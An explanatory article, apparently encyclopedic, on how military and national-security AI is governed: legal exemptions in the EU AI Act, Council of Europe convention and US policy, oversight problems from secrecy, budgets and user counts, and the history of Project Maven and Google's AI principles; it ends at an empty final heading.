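# Governance of AI development in military and national security settings

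## Who builds AI for security agencies, and which rules leave them out

National security AI is artificial intelligence built, adapted or used for armed forces, intelligence agencies and other bodies with a security mission. It ranges from office chatbots for soldiers to decision-support systems, which propose targets or plans for a person to approve, and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governing it means deciding who may build these systems, what limits apply to their use, and who checks that those limits are followed.

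Lawmakers have passed a fair number of laws on civilian AI since 2024, but most don't cover military or national security uses. Armies and spy agencies are instead subject to a mix of older law (above all the law of armed conflict), rules that the agencies write for themselves, and conditions that suppliers put in their contracts. Critics of this arrangement want open debate, outside oversight and international rules. Its defenders think these would hand decisions about defence to the wrong people, or to the enemy. Much of the disagreement is about who does the work and how much of it anyone else can see.

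### The builders

Military laboratories and research agencies pay for the early, uncertain stages of development. The best known is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds universities and firms rather than running its own laboratories. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, build some tools themselves and buy others. The US government owns national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, but contractors operate them.

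Traditional defence contractors supply weapons and sensors and, increasingly, the software inside them. Besliu (2026) reported in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that Germany's Hensoldt and Spain's Indra both take part in AI projects financed by the European Defence Fund. One project concerns AI that can adapt when military data are scarce, and the other concerns the automatic handling of cyber incidents across military networks. Indra also offers IndraMind, a product for both defence and civil infrastructure.

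The other group is commercial AI companies, which build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, is hard to place in either group. *How to deal with military AI’s Oppenheimer moment* (Afina, 2023) reports that it had a £75 million contract with Britain's Ministry of Defence as well as contracts with the National Health Service in England.

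In a 2024 memorandum, the White House noted that American security institutions had pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. With AI, companies usually develop a product for civilian customers first, and the military then adapts it. Security agencies therefore depend on firms that must also satisfy other customers and their own employees, and that sometimes have their own views about war.

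### What classification hides along the way

Classified information is restricted by law to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. Secrecy builds up over the life of a project, as with software that searches drone footage. The law professor Ashley Deeks wrote in Just Security, an online journal, that the Pentagon uses such software to find threatening activity, and ultimately possible targets, in thousands of hours of video.

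An AI system for a security agency can begin with a research contract. DARPA publishes many of its calls for proposals, so at this stage an outsider can read what the agency wants and roughly how its staff picture the battlefield. But the agency can classify the results.

In *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Deeks points out that even government lawyers will struggle to trace what data a contractor used to train its software. They may be unable to tell whether someone collected part of it without a legally required warrant. The digital rights group EFF expects agencies to argue that training data should be secret and that companies must keep the algorithms secret too.

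Sullivan notes that purchasing rules allow classified procurement and trial deployments under "urgent needs" authorisations. The public generally cannot see what contracts contain. The Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request federal records, does not apply to contractors. This secrecy can conceal poor products as well as good ones. Deeks cites reports that some contractors on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, had sold unremarkable technology by describing it in military jargon.

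Outsiders would most like to know the software's error rate once it is in service, but classification keeps the necessary data from independent researchers. Even insiders know the rate imperfectly, because they often cannot establish what was really on the ground. Sullivan reports that military researchers traced about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Those were largely human errors, from before tools of this kind were in use. Software might reduce or multiply such errors, depending on its quality, and outsiders could hardly tell which was happening.

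After a strike, observers may not even learn whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. If someone sues, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court on security grounds.

There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. An enemy who knew the software's blind spots would exploit them, and even Afina, a critic of unaccountable defence firms, calls opacity in the sector understandable. The harder issue is who, among the people with access to the secret information, has both the authority and the knowledge to object.

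### Three exemptions

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for AI according to risk. Article 2(3) limits the Act's scope in three ways. It leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whichever body they entrust with the task. It exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company does the work. It also exempts systems that are not sold or put into service in the Union but whose output is used there exclusively for these purposes.

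Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers systems that also serve other purposes. A private contractor gets the same exemption as a defence ministry.

Lawmakers gave their reasons for this exclusion in Recital 24, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. They wrote that national security remains the sole responsibility of member states under the EU treaties, and that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. When they amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, they rewrote other paragraphs of Article 2 but left the exclusion unchanged.

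The exemption may still be narrower than it looks. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argued that it conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity. Under that ruling, EU law applies when a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers. A court could one day narrow the exemption on that ground, and EU data protection law already applies to much security work in which private firms hold the personal data. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices also call for a narrow reading, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But the exemption covers national security and not public security, and the court's definitions of the two overlap. Vogiatzoglou expects some governments to classify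 border management as national security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention treats national security and defence differently (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to its national security activities, on the understanding that they are "conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law", including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. A state may therefore still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes defence without any such choice or condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

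The difference arises because the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps it out of defence, as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU join the convention. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, find this reason insufficient. They point out that the European Convention on Human Rights applies to national defence and has a procedure for suspending some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if it did not. They also call the security clause a blanket exemption, which is slightly too strong because the clause has a condition, though the condition mostly repeats obligations that states already had. The AI convention also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, so a military laboratory falls under both this exclusion and the one for defence.

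The United States has no comparable general statute, and its exemption is in the rules for the government's own use of AI. The main document is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum to agencies from the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and to stop using any such system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. The memorandum does not cover AI that serves as "a component of a National Security System".

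Federal law defines a national security system by its function. The definition covers computer systems used for intelligence work, code-making and code-breaking, command of forces, weapons, and other direct military or intelligence missions, as well as systems that need protection because they hold classified information. It excludes routine payroll, finance and logistics software, so the civilian rules apply to the Pentagon's software for those tasks but not to its targeting software.

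A companion memorandum on buying AI contains the same carve-out, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) contains it too, and also leaves the intelligence agencies out of the inventories in which the government lists its uses of AI. In a footnote, Vought cites a statutory definition of "agency" that omits government-owned, contractor-run laboratories that do defence research, so the memorandum does not bind these national laboratories in their own right.

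A separate set of rules still governs exempt national security systems. It includes a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and a set of ethical principles for the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addressed to fifteen senior officials, ranks above these. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, and it replaced President Biden's memorandum of 2024, as Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) explains. Some of the rules in Biden's version were in a classified annex. All of these rules are executive policy, written by the same branch of government whose officials must follow them, and a new president can replace them with a signature.

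### One model, two kinds of customer

A general-purpose model can draft letters for a bank in the morning and summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence service in the afternoon. Technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual-use. For AI systems of this sort, Recital 24 sorts out the main cases:

- If a developer sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the developer must comply. The army's own military use remains exempt.
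- If an army takes a civilian system and uses it for military ends, with or without changes, that use is outside the Act.
- If a police force or an aid agency borrows a military system, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act, and the borrower has to make sure that it complies.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The military exemption in Article 2 mentions only "AI systems", while the paragraphs on scientific research and pre-release testing mention both "AI systems" and "AI models". On a plain reading, a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties for the model even if it sells to an army, and the exemption covers only the applications the army builds on it, though a court might read the Act differently. It is even less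 clear how the Act would treat a model that a company made for one defence ministry and never put on the market.

The rule for borrowed systems may be weaker in practice than it looks on paper. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights network EDRi told Besliu that checking a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or trained the model. Vogiatzoglou, however, sees a commercial incentive to comply. A supplier to both markets would otherwise have to maintain a compliant and a non-compliant version, and building a separate product just to avoid the Act may not be profitable.

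In the United States, the rules that apply to an AI model depend on how it is used. The same model falls under Vought's memorandum when a farm agency runs it and under the security track when the NSA makes it part of an intelligence system. Almost the only rules that can stay with the model from one customer to the other are the supplier's usage limits, which are conditions in its terms or contract that forbid certain uses. This is a large part of why governments now fight over these limits, which get little attention in civilian use.

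### The double black box

Deeks uses the term "surrogates" for those who check secret government activity on the public's behalf: legislators, courts, lawyers inside the executive branch, inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of government agencies) and whistleblowers. They have always worked at a disadvantage, because classification hides national security decisions from almost everyone not involved in them. With many AI systems, users and often the programmers cannot see why the system produced a given recommendation. Deeks calls the use of such systems in classified decisions a "double black box", because outsiders cannot see the decision and the insiders who make it cannot fully understand how they reached it.

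Agency lawyers are probably the first to be affected by this. In an ordinary operation, a lawyer can ask the planner what facts the plan relies on. With a model, Deeks argues, the lawyer may not know which factors affect its output, or whether a treaty or statute that presupposes a human judgement allows the agency to use it. Influence shifts to the engineers, who decide what the system should prioritise and may have no legal training. Even without AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and so misinformed the court that supervises them. Deeks expects more such errors once agencies use neural networks.

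Members of Congress have trouble getting access to secret programmes and understanding the technical ones, and their staffs are small. Deeks describes Congress before mid-2023 as "woefully undereducated about AI". Judges hear few national security cases and tend to defer to the executive when they do. When an AI system makes an error, it is also hard to decide whom to hold responsible, since the fault could lie with whoever supplied the data, trained the model, bought it or relied on it.

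Inspectors general work backwards from a decision to the people and reasons behind it. If an agency chose a target because software gave it a high score, they cannot trace the reasons much further. Deeks thinks leaks also become a less effective check. A likely reason is that a whistleblower has to recognise that something is wrong, and few people in an agency can tell a bad model from a good one. Senior officials often cannot, and staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created, interviewed many who freely admitted that they did not understand basic concepts.

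Part of this argument is open to challenge, because a human analyst's hunch is opaque too, and software has an advantage over a witness: an auditor with good logs can rerun the same case with different inputs. But the logs only help a checker who has the clearance to see them and the skill to use them, and Deeks describes a shortage of such people. The limited evidence is a more serious problem. Deeks argues largely from the structure of the institutions and from older episodes such as the Gulf of Tonkin incident, the misreported attack that led Congress to authorise force in Vietnam. Documented cases of an AI system defeating a particular overseer are scarce, but they would also be scarce if Deeks is right, which makes the diagnosis hard to test.

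Deeks does not assume that officials act in bad faith. Besides new legislation, Deeks looks to less common checks from foreign allies, American states and technology companies, all of which have something the federal government needs.

### The case against self-regulation

Self-regulation means that a developer or user of AI writes, interprets and enforces its own rules. Companies do this through usage limits, and agencies do it through internal policy. Some argue that this is inadequate.

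1. A code binds only those who adopt it. One company may refuse to sell for a given purpose while its competitor sells. Afina makes the point with Palantir, which says that it has never done business in Russia: nothing prevents it from doing so later unless a contract forbids it.
2. A government can replace a supplier that refuses. The Pentagon's four parallel contracts of 2025 make switching easier, whatever their original purpose. NSPM-11 goes further and orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, as Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026) report in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.
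3. Secrecy removes the pressures that keep civilian firms careful. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, Sullivan observes, the judge notices, and when a hiring tool discriminates, its victims sue. Buyers desert a bad product. In military use the failure may stay classified, taxpayers bear the financial loss, and civilians on the battlefield bear the rest.
4. An agency that polices itself has reasons to go easy. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy calls for a review of funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Its staff can see which kind of mistake their superiors would rather they made.
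5. So limits that are to hold must come from someone whom neither the supplier nor the agency can overrule or dismiss: a legislature, a court, an independent inspector or, between states, a treaty.

The premise about replacement is weaker than it looks, because a supplier whose product is already in use has some leverage, at least for a while. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk over its usage limits. Sullivan notes that less than a day later, US forces reportedly used the company's model in opening their operations in Iran. The premise about secrecy also fits classified projects better than it fits a well-known company whose customers and staff can read its public policy and complain.

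The most common reply is that AI companies lack the legitimacy to decide how armies use AI. Voters choose governments and can remove them, but they don't elect company executives, so letting a firm veto what an army does with a tool passes decisions about national defence to people who answer to shareholders. Even Afina, who wants firms under tighter control, grants that the slow procedures of government exist to keep defence under democratic control. This is a good objection to companies acting as regulators, but a weak one to regulation by legislatures, courts and inspectors, whose claim to legitimacy is at least as good as a defence ministry's.

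Others point out that soldiers are already bound by the law of armed conflict, that a chain of command assigns responsibility for orders, and that soldiers can be court-martialled. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems must also meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Even Deeks thinks that many company officials are less attuned to the law of armed conflict than the US military is. But existing law may not be well suited to AI. Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, points to the rule of proportionality, under which a commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time. Software that finds many more lawful targets can therefore greatly increase total civilian deaths even if every strike is lawful.

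The last reply is that if one side restrains itself and its rival does not, the careful side may lose and the careless side will then set the rules. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that other countries will press on regardless. According to CNAS (2026), the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable models without guardrails to stay ahead. Sullivan quotes the Pentagon's strategy, which ranks moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

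The strength of the argument from rivalry depends on how much a given limit would disadvantage the side that adopts it. A ban on a useful weapon could be a serious disadvantage. A requirement to test software before relying on it might take some months and yield software that works, and an army gains nothing by being first to field a tool that misidentifies its targets. Speed also carries risks. Deeks warns that autonomous cyber tools on opposing sides could escalate a clash into armed conflict without any person deciding that they should. The argument also applies only to restraint by one side alone. Rivals could still accept limits together, provided that each can verify that the other is complying.

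## How much AI work is done for defence and intelligence

The effect that limits on military AI could have depends partly on how much military AI work there is and on whether armed forces or companies do it. No government publishes a full account of this work. Outsiders have budget requests, contract ceilings, lists of projects and user numbers, most of them American. These measure different things and can't be added together.

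### The American budget

The largest public figure comes from the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The Department of War's (the Pentagon's name since September 2025) *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and for a project to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. Of this, $46.0 billion would go to an "AI Arsenal", a network of mostly government-owned computing centres that the intelligence agencies would share. Another $6.8 billion is for building AI into existing equipment and office work, $2.3 billion is for two command systems (the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network), and $2.2 billion is for research on AI techniques. The book does not describe the remaining $1.2 billion.

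The request includes a separate line of $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. It overlaps with Drone Dominance, a $53.6 billion programme, and adding the two would count $39.2 billion twice. The other $14.4 billion of Drone Dominance is for defences against enemy drones.

Much of the $39.2 billion would pay for things other than AI. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), $16.9 billion would buy unmanned vehicles and $13.5 billion would go on logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers. Staff, exercises and upkeep would take $4.3 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion, for software and interfaces that let machines operate together, is the part most clearly related to AI. The vehicles may also use AI, but a drone that a soldier steers by video link doesn't need it.

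Congress has so far provided very little of this. Nearly all of the new money was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which leads the drone work, would get $53.6 billion through reconciliation and $1.0 billion through the regular budget. The Pentagon requested no money for the AI Arsenal through the regular budget. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that the procurement line for this infrastructure received nothing in 2025 or 2026.

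Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still running on stopgap funding in October. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*, but most of that is not for military AI. Drones and counter-drone systems would get $6.2 billion, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion* reported that in December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said reconciliation was no longer the path for next year, though the administration would look for "different vehicles". The $58.5 billion figure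 for American military AI is therefore a request rather than actual spending.

Even the size of the request is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service puts the request for the AI Arsenal at $29.5 billion, while the Pentagon puts it at $46.0 billion. The Service's tables leave out operating costs and classified funds, which probably explains most of the $16.5 billion gap. Operating costs alone can't explain the whole gap, because the reconciliation request contains only $16.0 billion of them for all defence-wide bodies together.

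Spending is also hard to compare with earlier years. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget and, excluding the AI Arsenal, $12.5 billion in its 2027 budget. Some of that growth is real, but the 2027 figure includes command systems, and officials have a reason to label projects as AI when their superiors want an "AI-first" force.

### Contracts, and a chatbot for three million people

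The Pentagon's four frontier-model contracts of 2025 are small compared with these sums. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* gives their combined value as up to $800 million, which is the most the government may pay. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI's contract at signing. The four contracts were for tailored prototypes built on models that the companies had already paid to train.

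The widest use of such models is fairly mundane. GenAI.mil, a website launched in December 2025, lets Pentagon staff use commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon meant it for all three million of its personnel, and the CDAO, the Pentagon's chief AI office, describes it as open to military, civilian and contract employees. Users may enter "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret.

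Officials reported that GenAI.mil had one million unique users by February 2026 (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By July it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September the Pentagon's top AI officer said that more than two million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The September figure is the most informative because it covers a single week, whereas the earlier two appear to include everyone who had ever logged in. It is about two-thirds of the three million intended users.

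A user count doesn't show what people did with the tool or whether it helped. BGR describes early reviews as mixed. Some staff liked it for memos, slides and award nominations, while others doubted that it could do much beyond office work, or worried about invented answers and leaks. Announcements are an even poorer measure. In February, MeriTalk listed Grok, xAI's model, as already part of the platform, and the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would join. Staff got neither until 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

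The Pentagon also plans versions of GenAI.mil for higher levels of classification. If it deploys them, the most consequential use will probably move to networks for which officials publish no such figures.

### Why project counts disagree

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had more than 685 AI projects in early 2021. Five years later, the number seemed to have fallen by almost half. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, gives 378 "use cases" as of February, and an NPR news story published by KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports more than 300 projects.

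The Pentagon's 2021 inventory counted AI projects and the later figure counts use cases, so the drop between them does not show that its AI work halved. Its budget requests for AI were rising sharply over the same period. The 2021 inventory drew largely on unclassified budget records, and one application could appear as several projects if several offices paid for parts of it. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone employs AI, and gives as an example Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, which finds objects in imagery and video for military commands. Maven can therefore count as one use case, the same as a small trial in a repair depot.

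The 2026 figure also depends on what each part of the Pentagon chose to report to the central AI office. A unit that buys a sensor that uses some machine learning may not consider it AI. Commercial chatbots are even harder to count, since GenAI.mil could be one use case, or more than 100,000 if each of its custom agents is counted separately.

Auditors need these inventories to choose which systems to inspect, and nobody outside the unit will inspect a system that isn't listed. But the inventories are close to worthless as a measure of how much AI the Pentagon uses, and a rise or fall between two of them means little unless both used the same definition.

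### Intelligence agencies

Even less is public about AI work at the spy agencies, which the White House leaves out of the civilian inventories. The Director of National Intelligence publishes only a total for the national intelligence programme, which was $81.9 billion in the 2026 request. The Pentagon separately disclosed a request of $33.6 billion for military intelligence. Neither publishes a breakdown, so AI's share is secret. One percent of the national programme would be about $0.8 billion, but there is no good public basis for estimating AI's percentage.

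The remaining evidence is scattered. In 2017 Dawn Meyerriecks, then a deputy director of the CIA, said the agency had 137 AI pilot projects. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, announced a programme worth up to $708 million to label imagery for training computer vision systems.

The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", and the Department of War gives details only at "a higher classification".

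### China and other countries

China publishes no military AI budget, so researchers study the notices in which its army invites bids and names winners. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, found 343 AI-related contracts among some 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and estimated that the army spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later Georgetown study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, for contracts won by 1,560 organisations.

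The two counts cover periods of different length and come from different searches, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Both miss whatever the army buys in secret, which probably includes its most sensitive systems. They are better evidence that the army's suppliers include a wide range of firms and universities beyond the old state arms makers.

Figures for other countries are thinner:

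- Britain announced in 2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons. Only part of that is AI.
- France set aside about €2 billion for military AI in its spending law for 2024 to 2030, or nearly €300 million a year.
- Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of roughly two million, by the estimate of Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.
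- Israel and Russia publish no comparable totals, although both use AI in war.

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from a Harvard study group, reports that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and should reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The last two figures match a forecast by MarketsandMarkets, a market-research firm. Such forecasts estimate suppliers' sales rather than adding up defence budgets, and outsiders can't easily check the definitions used. The Pentagon's request for 2027 alone exceeds the world forecast for 2028, which suggests that the two figures are based on very different definitions of AI.

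### A lower bound for American spending

A cautious estimate can start from the $58.5 billion request and remove everything doubtful.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Request for AI and joint command systems, 2027 | | $58.5bn |
| AI Arsenal: a multi-year sum that depended on reconciliation | $46.0bn | $12.5bn |
| Money without a description | $1.2bn | $11.3bn |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network, which may include ordinary networking | $2.3bn | $9.0bn |
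| Two smaller AI items in the reconciliation request, in case the remaining lines include them | $2.9bn | $6.1bn |

The Pentagon therefore asked to spend at least about $6 billion on AI in one year through the regular budget. This is a minimum for actual spending only if Congress provides the money. The figure also depends on the Pentagon's labels being accurate.

The estimate omits classified programmes, the intelligence agencies' own budgets, the nuclear weapons laboratories, and AI inside aircraft or missiles that the Pentagon buys under other headings. It also omits the $14.8 billion of the autonomy request outside Drone Dominance, because the public total doesn't separate software from vehicles. Adding back everything in the table except the AI Arsenal doubles this minimum estimate, so the true figure could well be several times higher.

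Companies spend far more. In April 2026 GAO put industry's reported investment in AI in 2024 at over $250 billion, about forty times the floor. That figure is similar to the worldwide total in Stanford University's AI Index, which includes mergers and share purchases as well as research and computing. A cleaner comparison is with Alphabet, Google's parent, which reported about $91 billion of capital spending for 2025, about fifteen times the floor, though its data centres also serve search, video and cloud customers. If Congress funded the whole AI Arsenal, the Pentagon would become a very large buyer of computing, but the $46.0 billion, spread over several years, would still be about half of what Alphabet spent in 2025 alone.

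### Who develops and who adapts

The gap in spending matters most for frontier models. The Pentagon could probably afford to train one, but it allocates about three times as much of its regular budget to applying AI as to research on AI techniques. Companies lead the development of frontier models, and security agencies buy from them.

Two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, found few projects with known military connections among those seeking artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of fields. Seth Baum's 2017 survey identified 45 projects in 30 countries, and a 2020 update by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum identified 72 in 37 countries. Both surveys used public information, such as acknowledgements of defence funding, so they would have missed secret programmes. Where they found no evidence either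 way, they recorded a project's military connection as unspecified. Many of the links they found were research grants to American academic groups, some of them quite small.

The Belfer Center notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI first banned military use of their models and later removed the bans. With the 2025 contracts, four leading developers would now count as having military connections. But a yes-or-no coding reveals little about how much a developer depends on military funding, since a company that earns a small share of its revenue from the Pentagon is coded the same as a laboratory that relies on defence grants.

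Security agencies play a far larger role in adapting and fielding AI than in training frontier models. They hold the drone footage and intercepted messages that military tools depend on, run the classified networks, and decide which systems reach soldiers. Rules on training frontier models would therefore apply mainly to companies, while rules on target selection would have to bind the agencies themselves. The AI Arsenal could blur that division because its plans include a "strategic training core", but it is still only a request.

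## Project Maven and Google's pledge not to build weapons

In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up a Pentagon team to apply machine learning to drone video of battlefields. The team's work, known as Project Maven, became an early test of whether a supplier's own rules can limit military AI. Drones were producing far more footage than analysts could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) that the Pentagon would not solve this by "throwing more people at the problem". Software would pick out people, vehicles and buildings, and analysts would interpret what it found.

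The first field trial came in December 2017, months before anyone at Google protested. At an undisclosed site in the Middle East, analysts ran the software on video from a ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. After a few days, it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). After a little over a week and several software updates, the figure was about 80 percent. These percentages don't separate missed objects from false alarms, and a false alarm is the worse error if someone later bombs the object.

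### The staff letter and the pledge

The Pentagon had announced Maven, but Google had not announced that it was supplying image-recognition software for the project. Employees found out in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them protested the company's part in "the business of war", according to Briefly's *Meet the Gods of AI Warfare*, which republishes a WIRED article. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* puts the number who signed a petition at roughly 4,000 and adds that several people resigned. Google had said its software was for non-offensive uses only. In June it told staff it would not renew the contract.

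On 7 June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles with a list of applications that the company would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
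- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Data Center Dynamics quotes the main wording of Google's pledge not to build weapons. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

This list might not have ruled out Maven. The principal purpose of software that labels trucks in drone video is to recognize objects, even if an officer then uses the label to plan a strike. Google decided for itself whether the list ruled out a project, and nobody outside the company could appeal.

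The pledge also didn't stop Google from selling services to governments with militaries. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract forbids the companies to deny service to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. But by agreeing not to cut off any government body, Google gave up the most obvious way to enforce limits on how its services are used.

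### Maven without Google

Maven continued with other suppliers, and their work produced the Maven Smart System. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) traces the project's development through interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. ECS Federal, a defence contractor, added and dropped companies as the work required, in 90-day development cycles. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and possibly as many as 70, including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon's cloud business. Palantir started as one of many suppliers and became joint lead contractor, responsible for the interface and workflow software.

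Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven day to day, wanted to connect intelligence with operations, and found willing partners in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the corps turned Maven from a tool for analysing video into one for directing artillery and air strikes. The Google employees who distrusted the "non-offensive" label were right, at least about where the project was heading.

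An explainer by the think tank CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and a public demonstration by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, show roughly how the system works:

1. The software collects data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
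2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and, with a few clicks, enters the detection into the targeting workflow.
4. The software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike the target by time, distance and fuel.
5. A person chooses one, and once the chain of command has approved the strike, a user can order it from the same screen.
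6. Analysts watch the effects on the live feeds and record the damage.

Large language models, starting with Anthropic's Claude, now let users query the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven remains a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because a person orders each strike. How closely that person can examine each proposed target depends on the number of targets.

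Palantir's first contract for the Maven Smart System, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to move Maven's contracts under Palantir's general agreement with the Army, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). That agreement covers all Palantir products and has a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

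The number of users has also grown. The 2024 contract initially covered five of the eleven US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field. By March 2026 all eleven used Maven. CSIS also lists NATO allies among the users, and NATO members had joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. In September 2026 James Mazol, a Pentagon official, said that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, and he linked the growth to the war in Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From 1 October a new licence opened the system to the whole Marine Corps, including reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

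Feinberg's memo also told officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September 2026. The Pentagon uses this term for an approved programme with its own place in the budget, which is much harder to cancel than an experiment. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as an order and did not report that officials had completed it.

### How well it works

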